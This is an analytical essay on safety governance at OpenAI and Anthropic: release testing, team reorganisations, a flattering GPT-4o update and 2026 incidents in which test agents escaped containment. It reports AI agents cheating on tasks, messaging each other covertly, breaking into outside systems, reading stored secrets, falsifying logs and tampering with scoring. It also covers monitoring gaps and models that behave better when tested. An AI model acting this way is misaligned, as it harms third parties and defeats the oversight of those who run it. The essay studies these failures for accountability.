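OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that the Preparedness team had compressed its tests into one week to meet the launch date. One anonymous source told the newspaper that the company had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. Another person, who worked on preparedness, said that the week was enough to complete the tests but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

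OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. These accounts could both be true. A team can run every test on its list in a week and still learn less than it would in a month, because a short test is likely to miss rare behaviour. The party invitations are a small detail, but they suggest that managers expected the tests to end in approval.

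*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2024 that staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that a later analysis found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's August system card rated persuasion "medium", which was within the limit for release. So the public record does not establish that the hurried tests let a dangerous model through.

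Pressure on testing time continued after GPT-4o. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers now had days to assess the newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. The Preparedness Framework update published a few days later relies on such tests to keep up with more frequent releases, with periodic deeper studies to check the tests. Automated systems can run thousands of trials overnight, but people still need time to examine unusual results.

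### The update that felt off, 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger or doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its own account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the new version had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, so the company had to weigh a few people's unease against favourable test results. It released the update and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

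OpenAI also wrote that none of the hands-on testers had explicitly raised flattery as a problem. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too flattering, but managers relied on the metrics instead. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, people who tried the model noticed something wrong before the release and could not stop it.

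The Safety Advisory Group presumably had no part in the decision, although the update reached hundreds of millions of people. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's most careful written process, did not apply because it covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, and flattery is not an ability of that kind. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies.

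OpenAI's response went further than its replies to the earlier episodes. It promised to test some updates with volunteers first, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the measurements looked good. If the rule on blocking launches had applied in April, the testers' doubts might have been enough to delay the update. Under the new rule, managers still weigh such doubts and make the decision, so testers do not approve releases themselves.

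### The reorganisation of 2026

By the time of the Musk trial, about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. Lopatto and Field report that Kolter listed their groups for the court. The safety systems team worked on safeguards and evaluations, and the Preparedness team dealt with the Preparedness Framework. Other teams handled alignment, the written rules for model behaviour, and investigations. Other groups had taken over some of the work of two dissolved teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

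OpenAI rearranged these teams in July 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who was given the new title of vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the memo, which *Wired* had first reported, and counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents his exit as part of a larger shake-up of the company's leadership.

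On 17 August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Other outlets repeated the story, for example in *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA* (Miranda, 2026).

An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the disagreement. The article first presented the closure as fact, but Constantin added the denial the next day and acknowledged that the publication should have asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

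| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Who handles biological and cyber risks? | Agreed: separate senior staff, working within existing teams |
| Whom do the risk leads report to? | Jain, according to OpenAI; nobody seems to dispute this |
| Whom do the safety teams report to? | Glaese, according to Chen's memo |
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | Disputed: no, according to the *Financial Times*; yes, according to OpenAI |
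| Does anyone below Jain combine the findings on all the risks? | Not public |

Part of the dispute may be about the word "team". If three specialists sit in three departments and all report to Jain, OpenAI can call them a team, and a journalist can reasonably say that the team has gone. It would be more informative to know whether the group has its own budget and computing power, and whether anyone has the job of studying all three risks together. In May 2026 that person was presumably Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February and whom TechCrunch describes as head of preparedness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy from the same month on how the company meets its legal duties, also lists a head of preparedness among those who can propose changes to it, but OpenAI's denial mentions only Jain.

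The reorganisation left the formal release process unchanged. The Safety Advisory Group still advises, the chief executive still decides, and the Foundation's committee can still intervene. But under the framework, the group works with the head of the safety organisation. That person now reports to an executive who is also responsible for research, so in terms of the three lines, the second line reports to a manager of the first.

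### Embedded or separate?

OpenAI has long argued for keeping safety work close to research. When its Superalignment team ended in 2024, the company said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its research. That September, it reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together.

The best reason for embedding safety staff is that many dangers begin in training. In the flattering update, for example, OpenAI says it added a training signal based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. People tend to like agreeable answers, and the new signal weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. A safety researcher in the training team could have questioned the signal before the run began. The testers saw only the finished model, when a correction would have taken much more work and the launch date was close.

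Timing matters even more for models that can do harm before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers safeguards during research and internal deployment as well as at release, and embedded staff can follow a model through all three stages. They also tend to understand the model better, because they know which checkpoint behaved oddly and which researcher to ask about it, and they can read the training logs without anyone's permission.

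Being a separate team did not give Superalignment much power either. It had a public promise of resources but still had to ask for chips. An executive in charge of both research and safety can move chips from one to the other without negotiating between departments. That can help safety staff a great deal if the executive agrees with them. If not, they no longer have a senior colleague outside research who could argue their case.

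Constantin's main objection is that no single team now has a full view of a model's risks. This matters because the risks interact. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist could find the hacking skills worrying but manageable, and a colleague in another department could conclude the same about the model's autonomy. Both could be right about their own subject without anyone having assessed the combination.

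The other objection is that a safety researcher who shares a manager and a deadline with the people training the model will find it harder to recommend a delay. The risk managers in JPMorgan's investment office, who partly answered to the head of that office, let traders exceed hundreds of limits. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and separated its certification unit from the design engineers, which left fewer opportunities for interference. Aebi and colleagues' study of bank risk officers also gives some support to separation. No comparable study of AI developers seems to exist.

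A merged department can also settle disagreements too early. If a safety lead wants another month of tests and a research lead wants to launch, Glaese can decide between them. The Safety Advisory Group may then receive a single agreed report and never learn that anyone wanted the extra month.

OpenAI could keep most safety staff close to training and have a smaller group outside research check their conclusions. Similarly, an independent assessor of car electronics may use assistants from the development team.

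The Safety Advisory Group could be that outside group. Its members come from several departments and receive the findings on all three risks, so OpenAI can fairly point to it when critics say that nobody sees all the findings together. But the group depends on reports from teams inside research, and if a team leaves out an awkward result, the group may not know to ask for it. Leadership also chooses the members and can replace them every year. The group would be a much better check if it had a few permanent staff of its own, direct access to the raw test results, enough computing power to repeat the tests, and a duty to tell Kolter's committee whenever leadership rejects its advice.

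## The Hugging Face breach: who saw the warnings and who could stop the test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Some OpenAI employees had noticed warning signs more than six weeks earlier. Others investigated an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued. OpenAI has since published a timeline, so readers can ask at each step who knew about the problem and who could have stopped the test.

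### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran thousands of copies of its models as agents, each working alone on one task for a long time. It gave them no direct internet access. It also switched off the filters that block customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

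No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use an internal server that supplied them with software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, estimates that 1,200 agents used the main message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. From 11 to 13 July, the attackers ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Some agents recognised this was wrong and refused to take part, but none tried to alert a human.

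### Who knew, and when

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the first message appeared on the server on 12 May, while the models were still in training, and agents had used the server to reach the internet by 26 May. Around that time, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom the team told, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members belonged to the safety function or had any power to stop the training run.

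Besides containing the agents, stopping the run in May could have limited how much the model learned to communicate without authorisation. OpenAI later found that serious forms of this behaviour, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the research model. It believes that training reinforced the behaviour.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and to agents that were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) treats this as the staff's own decision, but "advised" could also mean that someone else decided. Either way, the people closest to the evidence had a chance to call for a halt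 and saw no need for one. This may have been understandable, because testers of hacking ability hope to see some activity that looks like hacking.

The server crashed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had administrator control of it. The agents had taken control on 26 June. Responders took the server offline, closed the security hole they knew about and rebuilt the system, and testing resumed on 7 July. Responders had traced an alert to the agents' message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

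These leaders had the authority to stop the tests and had just seen a serious failure, but they didn't know the most important fact about it, which was that agents had spent six weeks finding ways around their restrictions. A repair is enough for a security hole in one server, but agents that behave this way call for a much stronger test environment before anyone restarts the test. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July and set up a new board the same day.

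Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another security alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, and at 17:37 they began stopping the test. In those five and a half hours, agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement a day later.

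Responders clearly had the power to stop the test on 19 July, and their colleagues presumably had it on 27 June. The June failure therefore seems to have come more from poor judgement, or from unclear rules about when to use that power, than from a lack of authority. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

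The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the technical report omits the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the on-call staff misread the evidence, feared delaying the test, or thought halting it was someone else's job. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents, so more may come out through the courts.

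### The monitors and the emails

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious plans. They covered many of its most important training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the research model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That is a weak reason to leave a capability test unmonitored, because companies run such tests to find out what a model can do.

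OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the version it had in July might have done worse. In October 2026, an outside review found gaps in the company's monitoring coverage.

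Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. In the version of the article that Business Standard carried, the employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

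OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary accompanying the *Straits Times* article. As summarised, the reply does not address the emails.

The central claim is fairly solid. The two employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages, and OpenAI has since confirmed that its monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong. It is unclear whether the employees had these particular tests in mind, and executives at a large company receive many warnings that turn out to be mistaken. But the executives who received this one had the authority to order more monitoring or allow more time, and they apparently chose to keep to the release date.

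### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research study the incident at its offices. They were supposed to have two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. The seven agreed questions were mostly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI suggested one of the questions, set the dates, and could remove any non-public information from the report. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text indicates otherwise.

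The investigation was planned to last two days, but extra visits greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI, the company under review, had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records chosen by a much simpler rule, which picked out any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

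Even six days was far too little time for people to read the records, which were often millions of words long. So the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two reports came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, so neither report explains the difference.

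The most serious limit was that the investigators had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its own investigation, and that the period they covered did not include the events of May. No independent investigator has therefore published a check on which employees saw the warnings and what they did about them. To learn this, the public depends on OpenAI's account and on the emails that *The New York Times* saw.

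An investigator who needs an invitation from a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, even without being paid. METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed for the analysis.

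### Why nobody could question the model

The investigators could not run the research model that had led the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The restriction began within days of the discovery. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, the day it agreed terms with METR, it found and shut down a checkpoint it had missed.

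OpenAI presents the lock as part of containing the incident. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI may also have wanted secrecy, since it removed details of the model's training and use from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. But a wish to keep outsiders away is probably not the main reason for the lock, because it was in place before OpenAI and METR had agreed on an investigation and it also applied to OpenAI's staff.

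The lock hindered safety work. Records show what the agents did in July, but not whether they would have stopped if an engineer had told them to, or what they would have done with an even more valuable target. Finding out would require running the model again under controlled conditions. OpenAI could have kept one copy in an isolated environment for this purpose and required both a safety employee and a security employee to approve each experiment.

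### A duty to stop within 30 minutes

The most important change OpenAI made after the breach is that teams are now expected to pause a run if they cannot rule out a serious alarm. Under the procedure described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once, at any hour. Those teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the run.

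A severe alert now stops a test unless someone can show a good reason to continue, whereas previously a test continued unless someone saw a good reason to stop it. On 27 June the responders could not have shown that the alarm was false, because it was real. If the rule had applied on 19 July and the teams had received the alert immediately, they would have had to pause the test by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

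The rule has gaps. It depends on the monitoring system rating an alert as severe, and the alert of 27 June came from an ordinary security tool, not from a monitor that reads models' reasoning. The people who judge whether an alarm is false also include researchers who want the run to finish. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it has not said publicly who makes the decision when safety and research staff disagree. It is also building a system that would automatically end a test when nobody answers an alert.

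OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during tests or reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the model uses. The requirement gives safety work a firmer claim on resources than the Superalignment team had, because researchers must now set aside computing power for monitoring before starting a run. Executives can still change the requirement, and they would have a strong reason to if a product were delayed.

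### The pause in training

OpenAI also stopped some of its training. Right after the incident, it halted work on its research computers that let advanced models run code or reach the internet, and then reviewed each project before letting it restart. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

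OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and gave a second reason, an upcoming model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company was delaying the release.

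The breach and the possible Critical rating probably both mattered, but the breach seems to have mattered more for the two-week pause. In September, OpenAI said the pause came after the incident and was a chance to secure its training systems. The possible Critical rating led OpenAI to extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including everyday work by staff.

The pause shows that OpenAI can stop training, even at great expense, when its leaders agree to, but not that safety staff could have forced a pause against the leaders' wishes. When OpenAI paused, the breach was already public and the company was under heavy outside pressure, including an open letter from prominent safety researchers calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development.

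### How OpenAI released Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI set out the terms of release:

- Only a small group of testers would at first be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Access for other defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
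- Astra would refuse more hacking requests than earlier models, especially from accounts that OpenAI considered risky.
- Monitors would watch Astra's reasoning and actions in customers' hands. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, a user might have to review a suspicious action before the task could continue. Elsewhere the task would simply stop.

OpenAI used a test based on the breach to support its decision to release the model. The test gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence that training fixed the known problem, but weaker evidence about unknown ones, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already studied and a capable model may recognise such a trap.

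### Who made the decisions

OpenAI's public accounts give precise times for what the agents did, down to the minute, but rarely identify the people who made the decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the test continue | On-call staff advised it; no decision-maker named |
| 7 July | Restart testing after the repair | Not named |
| 19 July | Stop the test | Incident responders |
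| By 23 July | Lock the research model | Not named |
| July and August | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Not named |
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical | Not named; the Safety Advisory Group normally assesses this |
| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | Not named |
| 1 September | Judge Astra's safeguards sufficient | Not named; the framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates |

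Pachocki presented the August changes to reporters. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", and Mia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to The Next Web. These statements show that senior leaders supported the pause, but not who proposed it or whether anyone resisted. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation and received regular briefings, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard of any warning before the breach.

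OpenAI has reasons not to name junior employees, who could face harassment for an honest mistake. It could still say which role was responsible for each decision. An on-call engineer who lets a dangerous test continue may need better training or clearer rules. If a research manager overruled the engineer, the company would need to change who makes the final decision.

### Rewriting the framework

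On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The existing version focuses on release and requires safeguards during development only for a model rated Critical. A research model that nobody planned to release could therefore be trained and tested for months with little scrutiny under the process that governs OpenAI's products. OpenAI wants the new version to cover both training and deployment, and intends to involve outside organisations.

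OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July, so many of the people with the most relevant experience had just changed jobs or managers. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework yet. To prevent a repeat of June, the framework would have to give a specific role the power to stop any test, including tests of models that will never reach customers. It would also have to require whoever investigates an alert to tell the people who decide whether to restart.

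## Anthropic: a named officer, published risk reports and a trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. The officer has to approve the decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. But the officer is also a founder and the company's chief science officer, so he is much closer to the people who build the models than a bank's chief risk officer should be to its traders.

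### From risk assessment to decision

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, seems to be the latest. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons or sabotages its developer's work. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

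Specialists inside the company assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The policy doesn't specify how independent these colleagues must be of the drafters. In a 2025 trial run, the two groups were separate. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two other people as internal reviewers. The Alignment Stress-Testing team did the review, according to Anthropic (2025).

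The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or release can go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the board. Directors therefore receive the criticism without having to ask for it, an advantage over OpenAI's process.

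| Person or body | Role under the policy |
|---|---|
| Internal specialists | Assess the risks and draft the report |
| Internal reviewers | Criticise the draft |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves the report and relevant development and release decisions; interprets the policy |
| Chief executive | Approves the report with the officer; proposes policy changes with the officer |
| Board | Receives the report and the criticism; approves policy changes |
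| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives the same documents and regular briefings; advises on policy changes; can demand an outside review |

The board and the trust must approve the report if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The policy doesn't specify who judges how heavily a report relies on this argument. If the two executives do, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval. Carmakers' engineers have a similar influence because their hazard ratings determine how independent their assessor must be.

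When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it must publish a separate analysis. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising those risks, and staff may already be using the model by then. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to allow that use and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The policy sets no minimum testing time and gives safety staff no standing right to see particular checkpoints, weights or training data.

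Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic now commits to delays only in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

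The company's argument is reasonable, but the change probably weakened its safety staff's position. Under the old policy, a researcher could point to a missing safeguard and say that the company had promised to stop. Now the researcher usually has to persuade two executives that the risks outweigh the benefits.

### The officer's other job

Jared Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, taking over from another founder, Sam McCandlish. Anthropic does not seem to have announced a successor. Fortune (2026) lists Kaplan among the signatories of an open letter calling for a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed.

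Kaplan would not count as independent under the Basel guidelines for banks or the rules for the strictest car reviews, because he helps lead the research that produces the models. As a founder, he also benefits financially when the models sell.

As the officer, he can also propose changes to the policy, interpret it and approve decisions under it. In May 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledges in its August Risk Report that its models may give such groups significant help, but says they don't meet the new threshold.

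Anthropic says the new wording follows the threat more closely, which may be true, and the board had to approve the change. But executives who were responsible for proposing the new threshold would also have had to respond if a model had crossed the old one.

As a founder, though, Kaplan has more standing than most safety officials. Ellul and Yerramilli's research on banks suggests that a risk officer's standing matters, and a chief executive would find it hard to ignore Kaplan or push him out. The greater danger is that he and Amodei agree too easily, since they built the company together and have similar reasons to want a launch. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, but because both must approve, a refusal by either should block the plan. No such refusal seems to be public.

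### What safety staff have examined

Anthropic has described fairly deep access for its safety researchers, but some of the work took place only after a model was in use.

| Document | What staff could examine | When |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4, October 2025 | The full report, including text withheld from the public | Months after release |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The full report, including text withheld from the public | Just after release |
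| System card for Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Several checkpoints, a version without refusal training, internal activations | A 24-hour review before wide internal use, then further study |
| Assessment of test incidents, September 2026 | Transcripts, activations, reruns of the models, training data | Months after the incidents |

Anthropic's technical employees generally, as well as the stress-testing team, could read the text withheld from the public in both sabotage reports. The July 2026 policy is more restrictive. At least 200 employees must receive the complete Risk Report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says it made this change because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. A group of 200 is still large enough to make a serious omission hard to hide, but the policy doesn't require the group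 to include safety staff.

Researchers have also been able to retrain models, one of the deepest forms of access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's own training environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring). Models had cheated in some of these environments, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

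The experiment is good evidence that faulty training tasks can produce dangerous behaviour. It required the company's training tasks and the computing power to use them, so an outside tester who could only query a finished model could not have run it.

But access did not ensure that people acted on what they found. By spring 2026, automated monitors were flagging faulty environments faster than staff could check them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so models kept training on faulty tasks longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

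### Mythos Preview: findings that changed the plan

In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks whose instructions mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

The company discarded three days of training and went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits. It then changed the tasks that had encouraged those habits. Staff could do this only because they could watch the training as it happened and had an earlier checkpoint.

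In April, Anthropic made a more expensive decision, limiting the model's release to a few partners because of its hacking skills. Gizmodo reports that around the same time the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security and related work. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards.

These decisions are better evidence of caution than a written policy is, because the company lost money and time by making them. They don't show whether safety staff could have forced unwilling leaders to make them, since Anthropic hasn't said who proposed them or whether anyone objected.

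Anthropic also corrected its account of its safeguards. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on 7 April, the company clarified that staff had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system to look for weaknesses. Readers of the first version could have thought the monitoring had passed a more complete test than it had.

In August, Anthropic disclosed another powerful model that it was keeping to itself. "Model 2" appears stronger than the company's best released model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is weaker evidence of caution because the model could simply be specialised for internal work, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

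### Opus 4.6: reviews that came after the launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The company's policy at the time required a written case about the danger of the model pursuing its own goals only if the model passed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like.

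The company wrote a sabotage report anyway, as it had promised to do for its more capable models, and published it five days after the launch. METR received a version on 3 March and published its assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on 12 March. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. METR was mainly concerned that the model might recognise tests and behave better during them, which would make the results look too good.

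A second review was more critical. Anthropic's first company-wide Risk Report, also from February, argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but customers had been using Opus 4.6 for three months by the time METR published its objections.

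The reviews also missed an important incident. In January, weeks before the launch, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real computer systems during a security test, but Anthropic discovered this only in August. METR had received the sabotage report without redactions, but the report could not include an incident Anthropic did not yet know about.

### The test incidents disclosed in July 2026

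Anthropic began to look for such break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. On 23 July, staff started to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and stopped all of the company's cybersecurity tests. By 24 July they had found six runs in which models broke into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

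Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, had created the environments. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's system and find hidden information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed had left a connection open.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
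| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Concluded that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

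OpenAI staff had seen warning signs and let the test continue, whereas nobody at Anthropic seems to have been watching closely enough to see any. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, so Anthropic missed it for about three months. Its security work that spring had concentrated on training and internal use, and the company has acknowledged that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally had automated systems check only a sample of the records afterwards.

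A sample can easily miss a few bad runs. If Anthropic had checked a random 10% of the records and recognised every break-in, the chance of finding at least one of the six runs would have been 47% (1 − 0.9^6). With a 1% sample, it would have been about 6%. The company hasn't published the size of its sample.

US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network records, and whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July. He complained that Anthropic had answered neither question and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The criticism is fair on the public evidence, because the review began only after another company's disclosure. Who was responsible also matters because Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed the other was checking the connection.

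Anthropic uncovered the January incident partly because it was preparing for an outside review. Its first search had missed some records, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further incidents as serious as these four.

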